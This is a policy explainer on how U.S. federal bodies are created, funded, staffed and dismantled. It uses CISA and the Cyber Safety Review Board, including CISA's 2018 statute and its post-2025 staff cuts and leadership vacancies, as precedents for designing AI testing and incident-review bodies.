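# CISA and the Cyber Safety Review Board as Precedents for AI Testing and Incident Review Bodies

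## How American federal bodies are created and ended

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and telecommunications. Congress created it by statute in November 2018. The Cyber Safety Review Board (the Board), also part of DHS, was a panel of officials and private experts that studied major cyber incidents and published its findings. An executive order that President Joe Biden signed in May 2021 led to its creation, and its first members took their seats in February 2022.

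As of December 2026, CISA still operates, but it has had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years and has lost a third of its staff (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). The Cyber Safety Review Board has no members. DHS dismissed its members in January 2025, partway through an investigation of Chinese hacking, and had announced no replacements by November 2026 (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*).

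CISA and the Board now serve as precedents for artificial intelligence. Two bills from the autumn of 2026 would each set up a board to investigate cyber and AI failures, one inside CISA and the other independent, and the Commerce Department already runs a center that tests AI models. Anyone designing such a body has to choose its legal form. CISA survived roughly because Congress created it, while a president created the Board. But understanding what "survived" means here requires knowing how federal bodies are created and who can dismantle them.

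### Statutes, orders and departmental decisions

The Constitution contains no explicit power to create agencies, but nobody seriously doubts that Congress has one. The Supreme Court wrote in 2010 that Congress's control over executive offices is "plenary", meaning complete, and covers their pay, their duties and whether they exist. *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), from Congress's own research staff at the Congressional Research Service, starts from this principle. A body that an act of Congress creates or requires is a statute-based body. To abolish it, both houses must pass another act, and the president must sign that act or Congress must override the veto.

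A president can still try to close such a body without new legislation, as Richard Nixon did. Congress had set up the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency, and required it to run its grant programs through June 1975. In January 1973 Nixon sent Congress a budget message with no money for the agency's next year, and the agency's head told grant recipients to start winding down. A federal district court in Washington stopped this. The budget message was only a request and the agency had money through the end of June, so the court held that plans to terminate the agency without new legislation were unlawful.

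This is a good precedent for a statute-based body, but there are few others like it. The Congressional Research Service describes the case law as limited and suggests this is because a plaintiff must show a concrete personal injury before a court will hear the case, and few people can show that a reorganization injured them. Congress and the White House usually settle these disputes by bargaining. So in practice the protection depends on someone being able to sue or Congress being willing to fight.

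An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that it has legal force only if it draws on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. It remains in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but any later president can revoke it with a new order, for any reason and without anyone's approval. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to post notices telling workers of their right not to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the 2001 order in 2009.

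Congress can also cancel an executive order if the order rests on delegated power, but only by ordinary legislation. No legislation is necessary if the president agrees that the order should go. Otherwise, Congress probably needs enough votes to override a veto. Richards cites a study suggesting that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders.

Department heads can create offices by their own decision. They usually rely on a general "housekeeping" statute, which lets them make rules for running their departments, and on their power to delegate work to subordinates. A Secretary of Labor set up an Administrative Review Board this way and had it make final decisions on whistleblower appeals. A federal appeals court upheld the arrangement although no statute mentioned the board. A later Secretary can generally reorganize or close an office created this way.

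A charter, the most limited of these instruments, is a committee's founding document and sets its purpose, scope and membership. The Board's charter, for example, tied its work to "significant cyber incidents" as defined in a 2016 presidential directive. A charter adds no authority beyond that of the official who issues it, and that official can rewrite it or let it expire.

The term "order-based body" covers any body that is based on an executive order or a department head's decision, because the executive branch can reverse either on its own. The Board depended on both. Biden's order directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish it, and the Secretary did so under a DHS statute that permits advisory committees but does not require them. A president could therefore end the Board by revoking the order, and a Secretary could end it by letting the committee lapse. A Secretary who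 did that would be ignoring a presidential instruction, but only the president could hold the Secretary to it, because executive orders routinely include a clause denying outsiders any right to enforce them.

A body can also move from one level to another when Congress codifies it, which means writing a body that already exists into statute. Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 through a reorganization plan, under a law that let presidents rearrange the government unless either house of Congress objected. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that one house alone cannot hold such a veto, which put the whole procedure in doubt. Congress responded in 1984 by enacting all the earlier plans into law, and the agency has had a basis in statute ever since.

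### Money and leaders

An authorization law lets a federal body exist or spend, but its money comes from an appropriation law, which provides funds for a period, usually a year. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending more than Congress has provided.

If Congress appropriates money to a named entity for a named job, the executive generally cannot give that money to a different entity. If Congress gives a department one lump sum, the department has wide discretion over how to divide it, and a small panel within the department has no claim to any particular share. Congress can also forbid spending on a body. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt issued an order that provided for a Legal Examining Unit within the civil service. Richards notes that Congress has repeatedly passed appropriations laws that forbid spending on the unit,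 which kept it unfunded without a repeal of the order.

The president nominates candidates for the most senior posts, including CISA's director, and the Senate must confirm them. This gives the Senate a check and individual senators leverage. A senator can place a hold, a notice of objection that usually forces the leadership to use scarce floor time on a nomination it would otherwise approve quickly. The previous nominee for CISA director, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April 2026 after his nomination stalled in the Senate for months. In November, President Donald Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* that Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, were already planning holds on the day of LoSapio's hearing.

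An acting official can fill a vacant post for a limited time, normally 210 days. A pending nomination pauses the count and a failed one restarts it, which is why Nick Andersen, acting director of CISA since February 2026, was not close to a deadline until November. *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026) describes how the administration was reportedly considering avoiding the limit by dropping the acting title and calling Andersen the "senior official performing the duties of" the director. This works because the limit applies only to the title and to the duties that the law reserves for the director alone. A department head can delegate the other duties.

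An agency can operate for a long time without a confirmed director, but at some disadvantage. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Starks that a confirmed director helps CISA compete for its priorities within the administration. Congress cannot fix this by statute. It can require an agency to have a director, but it cannot make the president nominate one, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws that shield the single head of an agency from dismissal.

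### Two neighboring provisions in the Homeland Security Act

The Homeland Security Act of 2002, which created DHS, has two short, adjacent sections that bear directly on CISA and the Cyber Safety Review Board. Govinfo, the government's online archive of official documents, publishes both in its text of the U.S. Code.

Section 871 (6 U.S.C. 451) concerns advisory committees, which are panels that advise an agency. A committee is discretionary if the agency chose to create it and statutory if Congress required it. The general law for both is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers open meetings, chartering, public involvement and reporting, according to the FDA, the drug regulator. Under the version reproduced by the Commerce Department (2024), the committees are to be "advisory only", and the officials they advise make the decisions. The Act covers every advisory committee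 unless the law that established the committee provides otherwise, apart from those of a few exempt agencies. A committee created by the president or an official ends after two years unless it is renewed, but Congress can set a different lifespan for the committees it creates, according to a note to the U.S. Code on the website CustomsMobile.

Section 871 gives DHS more room. It lets the Secretary establish whatever advisory committees the Secretary thinks necessary, appoint their members, and exempt any of them from the 1972 Act. The Secretary must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, announcing the committee, its purpose and its members. The section also preserves a waiver under the federal conflict-of-interest law for part-time outside members, which lets an official certify that the need for an expert outweighs the expert's financial stake in the subject.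 These powers are useful for a panel that reviews hacks with the help of people from the security industry, because they let it meet in private, discuss unpublished weaknesses, and seat people who would otherwise have to step aside.

Exempt committees still have a time limit, because section 871 sets its own. A committee ends two years after it is established unless the Secretary extends it by written determination, for no more than two years from the date of that determination. The Secretary can extend a committee any number of times, or end it by letting the period run out. The section does not give members fixed terms or protect them from dismissal, and it provides neither a budget nor subpoena power, the legal authority to compel documents or testimony.

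Section 872 (6 U.S.C. 452) lets the Secretary move functions between officers and "establish, consolidate, alter, or discontinue" units within the department by one of two routes. The first was a presidential reorganization plan, under a power that Congress granted in 2002 and that has since expired. The second, still available, is to send the relevant committees of Congress a notice with an explanation and then wait 60 days. Lawyers call this a report-and-wait requirement, and the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* treats it as a standard oversight tool. A committee that opposes the plan can complain, threaten the budget or try to pass a law, but since the 1983 *Chadha* ruling it cannot block the plan by its own vote.

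Section 872 does not let a Secretary use the notice route to abolish any agency, entity, unit, program or function "established or required to be maintained by statute". A Secretary therefore cannot abolish CISA by giving sixty days' notice. The limit does not protect a committee that a Secretary chose to create under section 871.

The limit is also narrow, because it covers only abolition. The Secretary can still move a function or alter a unit. The Secretary moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from the Transportation Security Administration to Immigration and Customs Enforcement in 2003, and moved it back in 2005. The text leaves open how far a unit can shrink before "alter" becomes "abolish".

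### Four things a body can lose

It helps, then, to stop asking whether a body survived and to ask about four separate things:

- Its legal existence: the statute, order or charter that makes it a body in the first place.
- Its members or leader: the people with authority to act in its name.
- Its money and staff.
- Its output: the reports, warnings, tests or services that were the reason for having it.

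Only Congress can legally abolish a body created by statute, but either the president or the Senate can leave it without a confirmed leader. Congress can cut its funding, and the executive branch can cut its staff. The body can also stop producing work without anyone deciding that it should.

Writers tend to confuse the four legal conditions. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, writes that Trump "summarily disbanded the Board", while Hanson calls the same Board empty. An empty board needs only new appointments to start again, whereas a disbanded one needs a new legal act. An empty board with a two-year limit will also need a new legal act if nobody signs an extension before the limit expires. Rosenzweig also describes CISA as "without a leader since January 2025", which is true of confirmed directors but overlooks Andersen, who has led the agency without being confirmed.

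CISA still exists in law, but nearly 1,000 of its employees have been fired or have quit since January 2025, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). In September 2026, about 250 new hires were waiting for security clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). The agency has still published a new strategy under its acting director, and a former DHS official told Starks that morale was recovering.

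The effect of the cuts on CISA's output is harder to establish. In August 2026, Democratic members of the House asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to investigate, saying little was known about it. The Board finished three reviews, the last in April 2024.

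## The 2018 law that created CISA

CISA began as the National Protection and Programs Directorate, which DHS formed in 2007. A statute enacted after Hurricane Katrina had moved most of the department's preparedness work to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and DHS announced that it would rename what was left, effective March 31, 2007. DHS made the change under section 872, the Secretary's reorganization power, according to its 2016 report to Congress, *Cyber and Infrastructure Protection Transition Way Ahead*.

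The directorate was therefore based on an order, but no Secretary could abolish the parts of it that were set out in statute. The Homeland Security Act already provided for some of these, including an Office of Infrastructure Protection, and in 2014 Congress authorized the directorate's round-the-clock cyber operations center.

It also grew quickly, from a few hundred headquarters staff to more than 3,000 federal employees and 13,000 contract guards by 2016, partly because it had absorbed the service that protects federal buildings.

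### Why its leaders wanted a statute

The directorate's leaders said they had the authority they needed to protect federal networks and work with companies, Federal News Network's *When it comes to cyber, NPPD says everyone knows it's in charge* reported. They said they lacked only the authority to restructure and rename the organization.

The directorate's name was a nuisance. Chris Krebs, who ran it in 2018, called the name "incomprehensible and unpronounceable" at an event that MeriTalk covered. The directorate depended on companies calling it for help, so it had some reason to care whether they knew what it did. Its structure was also a problem. DHS told Congress that the cyber and physical security teams had developed separately and were confusing the companies, states and cities that both approached.

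In the December 2017 House debate, published on govinfo, Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, argued that the bill would give the directorate the same standing as agencies such as the Transportation Security Administration, and that a clearer mission and better morale would help it compete with the NSA and the CIA for scarce talent. Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, wanted to settle an older argument about whether civilians or the military should protect domestic networks in peacetime. He favored civilians, based in the new agency.

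Nobody in the debate offered much evidence for these predictions. In *DHS cyber-agency bill may finally come to pass*, Mitchell and Miller (2018) reported on the final push for the bill and asked whether creating the agency would improve cybersecurity.

A new name needed an act of Congress in 2018, although it had not in 2007. According to a footnote in DHS's 2016 report, annual appropriations laws by then barred the department from spending money on a section 872 reorganization, though section 872 was still law. The department also wanted to remove some leadership posts that the Homeland Security Act required, and only Congress could do that. Suzanne Spaulding, who then led the directorate, called DHS "uniquely restricted" among federal agencies, according to Defense One's *US Homeland Security Could Get Its Own Cyber Defense Agency* (2016).

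In 2015, members of Congress learned from leaked press reports that DHS planned to reorganize the directorate, and heard that its leaders meant to make some of the changes unilaterally. The House unanimously passed a bill forbidding any reorganization of the directorate without congressional approval. At a hearing the next day, John Ratcliffe, a Texas Republican, told Spaulding about the vote and reminded the witnesses that Congress makes the laws (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2016).

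### Three years for a popular bill

Almost everyone agreed that the directorate should become an agency, but it still took three years. A disagreement about design caused part of the delay. The Obama administration wanted to merge much of the cyber and physical security work, because a hacker can now damage a pipeline and companies increasingly manage both risks together. House Republicans wanted to keep cyber specialists in their own division. They also disagreed about where to put the department's fingerprint and face database. A House committee approved its own version of the bill by voice vote in June 2016, but it did not become law.

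Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, tried again in 2017 with H.R. 3359, which the committee approved by voice vote in July. The committee's report on the bill, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2017* (2017), includes letters from the chairmen of three other committees. Each agreed to let the bill proceed while reserving a claim over its subject. Bill Shuster of the transportation committee made his consent conditional on agreed changes to the text. The House passed the bill on December 11, 2017.

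The bill then stalled in the Senate for almost ten months. Ron Johnson, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, supported it but had folded it into a much larger bill to reauthorize all of DHS, which raised other disputes, potentially including immigration. Johnson tried and failed to attach it to a spending law in March 2018 and to the annual defense bill in August. He blamed "turf wars" with the Senate Intelligence Committee. Sources told The Hill, for *Name change eludes DHS cyber wing, spurring frustration*, that the intelligence committee's complaints were about the larger bill and not the cyber agency. By then Vice President Mike Pence had publicly demanded a vote, and a group of trade associations led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted one too.

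The Senate passed an amended version of the cyber bill as a standalone measure on October 3, 2018. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Johnson-backed Legislation to Establish DHS Cybersecurity Agency Passes Senate* quotes Johnson calling it "ridiculous" that DHS needed an act of Congress to make the change. The House accepted the Senate's version on November 13, and President Trump signed it on November 16 (White House, 2018).

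The delay is probably the most useful part of this history for anyone designing an AI body. The bill created no new powers, cost almost nothing and had support from two administrations, both parties and industry, yet it still took three years and required a chairman willing to drop the larger bill.

### What the text does

Public Law 115-278, the *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018*, adds a new title to the Homeland Security Act. Its central provision renames the National Protection and Programs Directorate the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Congress thus codified an existing office under a new name rather than creating a separate agency. Any mention of the directorate in an older law or regulation is now treated as a reference to CISA.

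A Senate-confirmed Director heads the agency and reports to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The law allowed the incumbent head of the directorate to stay on, so Krebs, whom the Senate had confirmed in June 2018, became the first Director without another vote.

The law gives the Director eleven duties. The main ones are to:

- lead the agency's cybersecurity and infrastructure security programs
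- carry out the Secretary's responsibility for securing federal information systems
- coordinate a national effort against risks to critical infrastructure
- give technical help to infrastructure owners "upon request"

The Director must also make the agency's divisions work together, and must do whatever else the law prescribes or the Secretary delegates.

CISA has three divisions, for cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications. This structure is closer to the House's design than to the Obama administration's. The House also got its way on the biometric database, which went to the department's management office. The president appoints the heads of the first two divisions without Senate confirmation. The Secretary can move functions between those two divisions under a 60-day report-and-wait requirement like the one in section 872, but must also certify that the change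 is necessary and tell the public.

Much of the rest of the law renumbers existing sections of the Homeland Security Act and moves them into the new title, including those on the cyber operations center and on the system that detects intrusions into federal networks. This gathered into one place powers that Congress had granted piecemeal since 2002. The House committee gave "codification of essential existing activities" as one of its aims, along with better congressional oversight.

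The law also leaves the authority of other federal agencies unchanged. The final text specifically preserves the Energy Department's role in the energy sector's cybersecurity, which the House bill had not mentioned. That provision probably came from an amendment by Lisa Murkowski, the Alaska Republican who chaired the Senate's energy committee.

### What the text leaves out

The law gives the Secretary no new authorities, "including programmatic, regulatory, or enforcement authorities", and authorizes no additional money. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the House bill would have a "negligible" effect on the federal budget.

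CISA began with no general power to regulate private companies. It inherited one regulatory program, which set security standards for high-risk chemical plants, but Congress let that program expire in July 2023. Earlier legislation also allowed CISA to direct civilian federal agencies to fix weaknesses in their systems. It had to rely on persuasion with almost all private companies.

The law requires the Secretary to provide "a staff of analysts having appropriate expertise" but sets no minimum for staff or budget. Many of the powers in the new title formally belong to the Secretary, who exercises them through the agency, so a Secretary who loses interest in CISA's work has wide discretion to neglect it.

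The law also gives the Director no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the president can fire the Director at any time and for any reason. Courts might well have struck down such a protection anyway.

### The first Director's dismissal

During the 2020 election, CISA helped state and local officials secure their voting systems and ran a web page that corrected false rumors about the vote. On November 12, 2020, it published a joint statement by federal, state and industry election officials that called the election the most secure in American history. Trump was claiming that fraud had decided the result. On November 17, almost exactly two years after the law took effect, he announced on Twitter that he had fired CISA's director, Christopher Krebs.

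Krebs's deputy, Matthew Travis, resigned the same night under pressure from the White House. Brandon Wales, the agency's senior career official, served as acting director until the Senate confirmed Jen Easterly in July 2021.

The agency kept its legal existence, staff and funding, and it continued its work. In December 2020, investigators found that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software. On December 13, less than four weeks after the dismissal, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected products.

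I don't think the statute explains all of this. Trump had two months left in office and had fired the agency's director, with no apparent plan to dismantle the agency itself. Nobody tested the legal bar on abolition in 2020. It may have mattered as much as the statute that a career deputy could take over at once and that Congress still supported the agency.

### Duties that Congress added later

Congress showed its support for CISA within weeks. On January 1, 2021, it overrode Trump's veto of the annual defense bill, which strengthened the agency. CISA could now hunt for intruders on other civilian agencies' networks without asking permission. It also gained a narrow subpoena power. When it finds a vulnerable system on the internet and cannot tell who owns it, it can compel an internet provider to identify the owner so that it can warn them. The law also required future Directors to have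 at least five years of relevant experience.

Congress later gave CISA smaller jobs. An act of October 2021 required the agency to study the cyber risks schools face and recommend ways to reduce them, and CISA published its findings in January 2023.

The largest addition was the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which President Biden signed on March 15, 2022. It requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. If a company does not report, CISA can ask it for the information and then issue a subpoena. Before the act, CISA had relied on voluntary cooperation.

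The duty does not bind anyone until CISA issues a final rule defining which companies and incidents it covers. Congress required a proposed rule by March 2024 and a final rule within 18 months of the proposal's publication, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published the proposal in April 2024 and estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations. It then missed the fall 2025 deadline for the final rule.

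In early 2026 CISA scheduled public meetings for March and April to collect more comments on its reporting rule. A lapse in DHS's funding forced it to postpone them until June. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that the lapse would probably delay the rule as well. In July CISA expected to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule was still not final on September 4, when Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) wrote *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, and companies had no obligation to report under a law more than four years old.

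## CISA since January 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, CISA had roughly 3,400 employees and an annual budget of about $2.9 billion. By the end of the year it had about 2,400 employees, though Congress had not yet cut its budget. The administration has not asked Congress to abolish the agency, and the Secretary of Homeland Security cannot abolish it alone.

### Staff and programs

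Lawmakers and reporters usually call this loss a third of the workforce, though on these round numbers it is slightly under 30 percent. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting initiative, led the reductions. Probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with little protection against dismissal, were cut first. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that CISA also lost members of its red teams, which simulate attacks on a network to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Many other employees accepted government-wide offers to resign or retire early. None of this needed a new law, because the 2018 act sets no minimum number of staff.

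During the government shutdown of October 2025, DHS also sent layoff notices to some CISA employees. The law that reopened the government in November reversed layoffs made during the shutdown, but it did not cover the much larger number of employees who had already resigned.

CISA ended some programs and lost the people behind others. In early 2025 it stopped funding the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which election offices warned one another about threats. It also lost David Stern, whom Greig calls the driving force behind an initiative that warns organizations about ransomware.

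Most of the evidence that CISA's work has suffered comes from people's accounts. Industry leaders and state and local officials told one senator about "reduced responsiveness and support". Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, sees fewer alerts coming from CISA and blames lower staffing and funding. His claim about alerts should be the easiest to check, since CISA publishes most of them.

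CISA has no authority over state election offices, so its election work depends on officials inviting it in. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that some of those officials now fear Trump has compromised the agency. Hiring more staff will not by itself restore their trust in CISA.

CISA has kept working with the staff it has. In August 2025 it joined the National Security Agency and the FBI in a major warning about Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into American telecommunications networks. Bhakta reports that CISA has also begun helping to build a classified system for evaluating which AI models are powerful enough to deserve government scrutiny.

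CISA's leaders now want to replace some of its lost staff. Acting director Nick Andersen said in early 2026 that the agency planned to hire 300 people, and Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin described a plan to rebuild it within a year. According to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the roughly 250 recruits awaiting clearances in September would go first to operational teams and regional offices. Even if all 300 arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will have replaced less than a third of the staff it lost.

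The White House's fiscal 2027 budget request, by contrast, proposes eliminating nearly 900 more positions. Clark and Mannix report that this could require 900 layoffs, though the number might be smaller because many of CISA's funded positions may be vacant. Even so, it is hard to see how the agency could carry out both plans.

### Three acting leaders and two nominees

Jen Easterly, the last Senate-confirmed director, left with the Biden administration. Bridget Bean, a senior official at the agency, ran it for the first few months of 2025. Madhu Gottumukkala, who became deputy director that May, then served as acting director. DHS removed Gottumukkala from that role in February 2026 after what Greig describes as a series of scandals, and Andersen took over.

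Trump nominated Sean Plankey as CISA director in March 2025. Two senators held up the nomination for reasons largely unrelated to his qualifications. Ron Wyden wanted CISA to publish a 2022 report on weaknesses in the telephone network. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, reportedly objected to DHS's treatment of a Coast Guard shipbuilding contract with a company in his state. Plankey withdrew after more than a year.

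The objections to Michael LoSapio, whom Trump nominated in November 2026, are about LoSapio himself. At the confirmation hearing on November 19, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked whether the Capitol was attacked on January 6, 2021, and LoSapio said no. He also declined to say who won the 2020 presidential election. Trump had fired CISA's first director over the same subject. Thom Tillis and Wyden then announced their holds. Wyden said an "insurrectionist Palantir executive" could not run the nation's cyber and election security, according to Hilden's *GOP senator's defection imperils Trump's last-minute nomination spree*. Tillis gave no explicit reason.

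LoSapio, the nominee for CISA director, gave senators only high-level answers when asked how to restore the agency after two years of cuts (Geller, 2026, *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). LoSapio promised to study the agency's gaps, report back to the committee, and ask for more money if the analysis showed a need for it.

Matishak expected the committee to vote after Thanksgiving, which leaves only the last weeks of the session for a full Senate vote. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire will chair the committee that handles the nomination. The Senate normally returns unconfirmed nominations to the president when a Congress ends, so LoSapio may have to start again under a less friendly majority. CISA could easily go more than two years without a confirmed director.

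### What the administration asked for and what Congress gave

The administration asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by $495 million, or about a sixth, for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In June 2025, a House subcommittee instead proposed cutting $134 million, MeriTalk reported. Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, then offered an amendment that would have brought the bill closer to the president's request, according to The Hill's *House Republicans advance 2026 Homeland Security funding bill*.

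House and Senate negotiators settled on $2.6 billion for CISA in January 2026. That was $268 million below the 2025 level and $227 million above the request, according to House Appropriations Democrats' *Homeland Security*, a summary of the bill. Congress therefore kept a little under half of the money the administration wanted to cut, though its own cut had doubled since June.

| Fiscal year | Administration's request for CISA | Congress's response |
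|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Cut of $495 million | $2.6 billion, a cut of $268 million |
| 2027 | Cut of more than $700 million and nearly 900 positions | House bill: $2.4 billion, a cut of about $250 million |

The negotiators also tried to protect the workforce directly. They set aside $20 million for "critical positions", divided evenly among five programs, including those that hunt for intruders and manage software vulnerabilities, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). They directed CISA not to cut staff so far that it could no longer "effectively carry out its statutory missions". They also restored money for the election information-sharing center.

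That last instruction appears in the joint explanatory statement that accompanied the bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels* (2026). Agencies usually follow such statements because the same committees write next year's budget, but courts do not generally treat them as law. The instruction also doesn't specify how many people are sufficient, and it came a year late, after nearly all of the departures. CISA lost those employees even though Congress had provided money for a larger agency, through a full-year stopgap law that Painter (2026) of the Congressional Research Service describes as mostly carrying forward the terms of the 2024 budget.

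Funding lapses also did CISA some harm. DHS went without funding three times in fiscal 2026, for 43 days, four days and 76 days, according to News From The States. These lapses cover more than half of the period from October 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026, when Trump signed the law that ended the last of them. The longest came from a dispute over immigration enforcement, in which Senate Democrats wanted restrictions on immigration agents after federal officers had shot and killed two U.S. citizens. CISA's funding was held up because it is part of DHS, and its legal form made no difference. A new AI body inside a large department would be exposed to the same risk.

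For fiscal 2027, House Republicans again proposed a smaller cut than the administration requested. Their bill would give CISA $2.4 billion, including $31 million for hiring, CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut* reported. They also said they were moving $100 million from earlier appropriations to CISA's core missions, which would soften the cut. The two figures in the 2027 row of the table may not share a baseline, because the White House published its request before Trump signed the 2026 funding law. The government began the new fiscal year in October under another stopgap.

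### The arguments over the cuts

The administration's complaint about CISA's mission goes back to 2020. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the White House accused the agency of caring more about censorship than about protecting critical systems. The accusation concerned CISA's work on election rumors and disinformation, which included contact with social media companies. Biden officials denied that the work had limited anyone's speech and said it had already ended.

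The second complaint is duplication. The White House argued that other federal and state programs already did some of CISA's work. House Republicans described their 2027 cuts as "strategic reductions to redundant, unauthorized, or duplicative contracts, positions, and programs". "Unauthorized" probably has its technical meaning here, spending that no authorization law provides for. An agency that grows by taking on useful work before Congress authorizes it is easy to criticize on this ground.

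The administration also wanted to save money. DOGE has claimed more than $215 billion in savings across the government, but Dominik Lett, a budget analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, has argued that errors in its public accounts make the figure hard to verify. LoSapio made a better case for saving money at the hearing, telling Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, that more money does not necessarily mean more security and that the right spending reduces risk. That is surely true, but it does not show that the spending the administration cut did little to reduce risk.

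Critics answer that CISA shrank just as the threats grew. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, has accused the administration of "starving CISA of personnel, resources and leadership". Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, stressed the loss of experienced career staff and asked in June 2026 whether the cuts had weakened support for the states (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). Some Republicans have also worried about the staff losses.

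Even if the censorship complaint is entirely correct, it applies to only a small part of what CISA lost, which included red teams that had no role in moderating social media posts. Congress directed its $20 million to five programs, all close to the core mission that the administration says it wants to protect. CISA's plan to hire 300 people also suggests that its leaders found the cuts too deep. Critics of the cuts have not yet shown that any particular attack succeeded because the agency was short-staffed.

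In August 2026, House Democrats requested a Government Accountability Office (GAO) study that might settle some of this. Geller (2026), in *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*, reports that five members of the Committee on Homeland Security asked how the cuts had affected CISA's ability to carry out its required missions, protect critical infrastructure and respond to new threats. A GAO spokesperson confirmed receiving the request and said the office was deciding whether and when to do the work. The GAO's leadership is also in dispute. Hilden reports that on the day of LoSapio's hearing, Tillis placed a hold on Eric Ueland, the White House budget official Trump had nominated to run the GAO, over doubts that Ueland could oversee the administration objectively.

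### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also abbreviated CISA, has fared very differently from the agency over the past two years. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another under the law's terms. The information is also exempt from public records requests, and sharing it with the government does not waive legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy. Without these protections, a company's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to share such information.

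Congress gave the law a ten-year life, and it expired on September 30, 2025. Since then Congress has revived or extended it three times, each time inside a funding bill:

- On November 12, 2025, the law that ended the 43-day shutdown revived it through January 30, 2026.
- On February 3, 2026, after another gap of a few days, a second funding law extended it through September 30. Congress made this extension retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.
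- In September, a stopgap moved the date to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

In early December 2026 the law is therefore in force but has only days left to run.

Hardly anyone opposes the information sharing law. The administration wants a long-term renewal without other changes. The House Committee on Homeland Security voted unanimously in 2025 for a bill that would extend the law to 2035, and Peters has sponsored two bipartisan Senate bills to do the same. On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defense bill, arguing that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws too quickly for defenders who do not share what they know. The House version of the defense bill includes the extension and the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups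 mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, is the obstacle to a long-term renewal. He will support one only with an amendment that would bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The amendment mostly responds to the conduct of the agency and the FBI, and Peters accuses Paul of conflating the agency with the law. Both the House bill and one of Peters's bills would rename the law, perhaps partly to avoid that confusion.

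Paul said in late 2024 that he would like to eliminate CISA, the agency, but conceded that this was unlikely. The agency's statute has no expiry date, so abolishing it would take a new act of Congress. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, also known as CISA, does expire, so a chairman who opposes it only has to block its renewal. An AI body with a sunset clause could be ended the same way, however popular it was.

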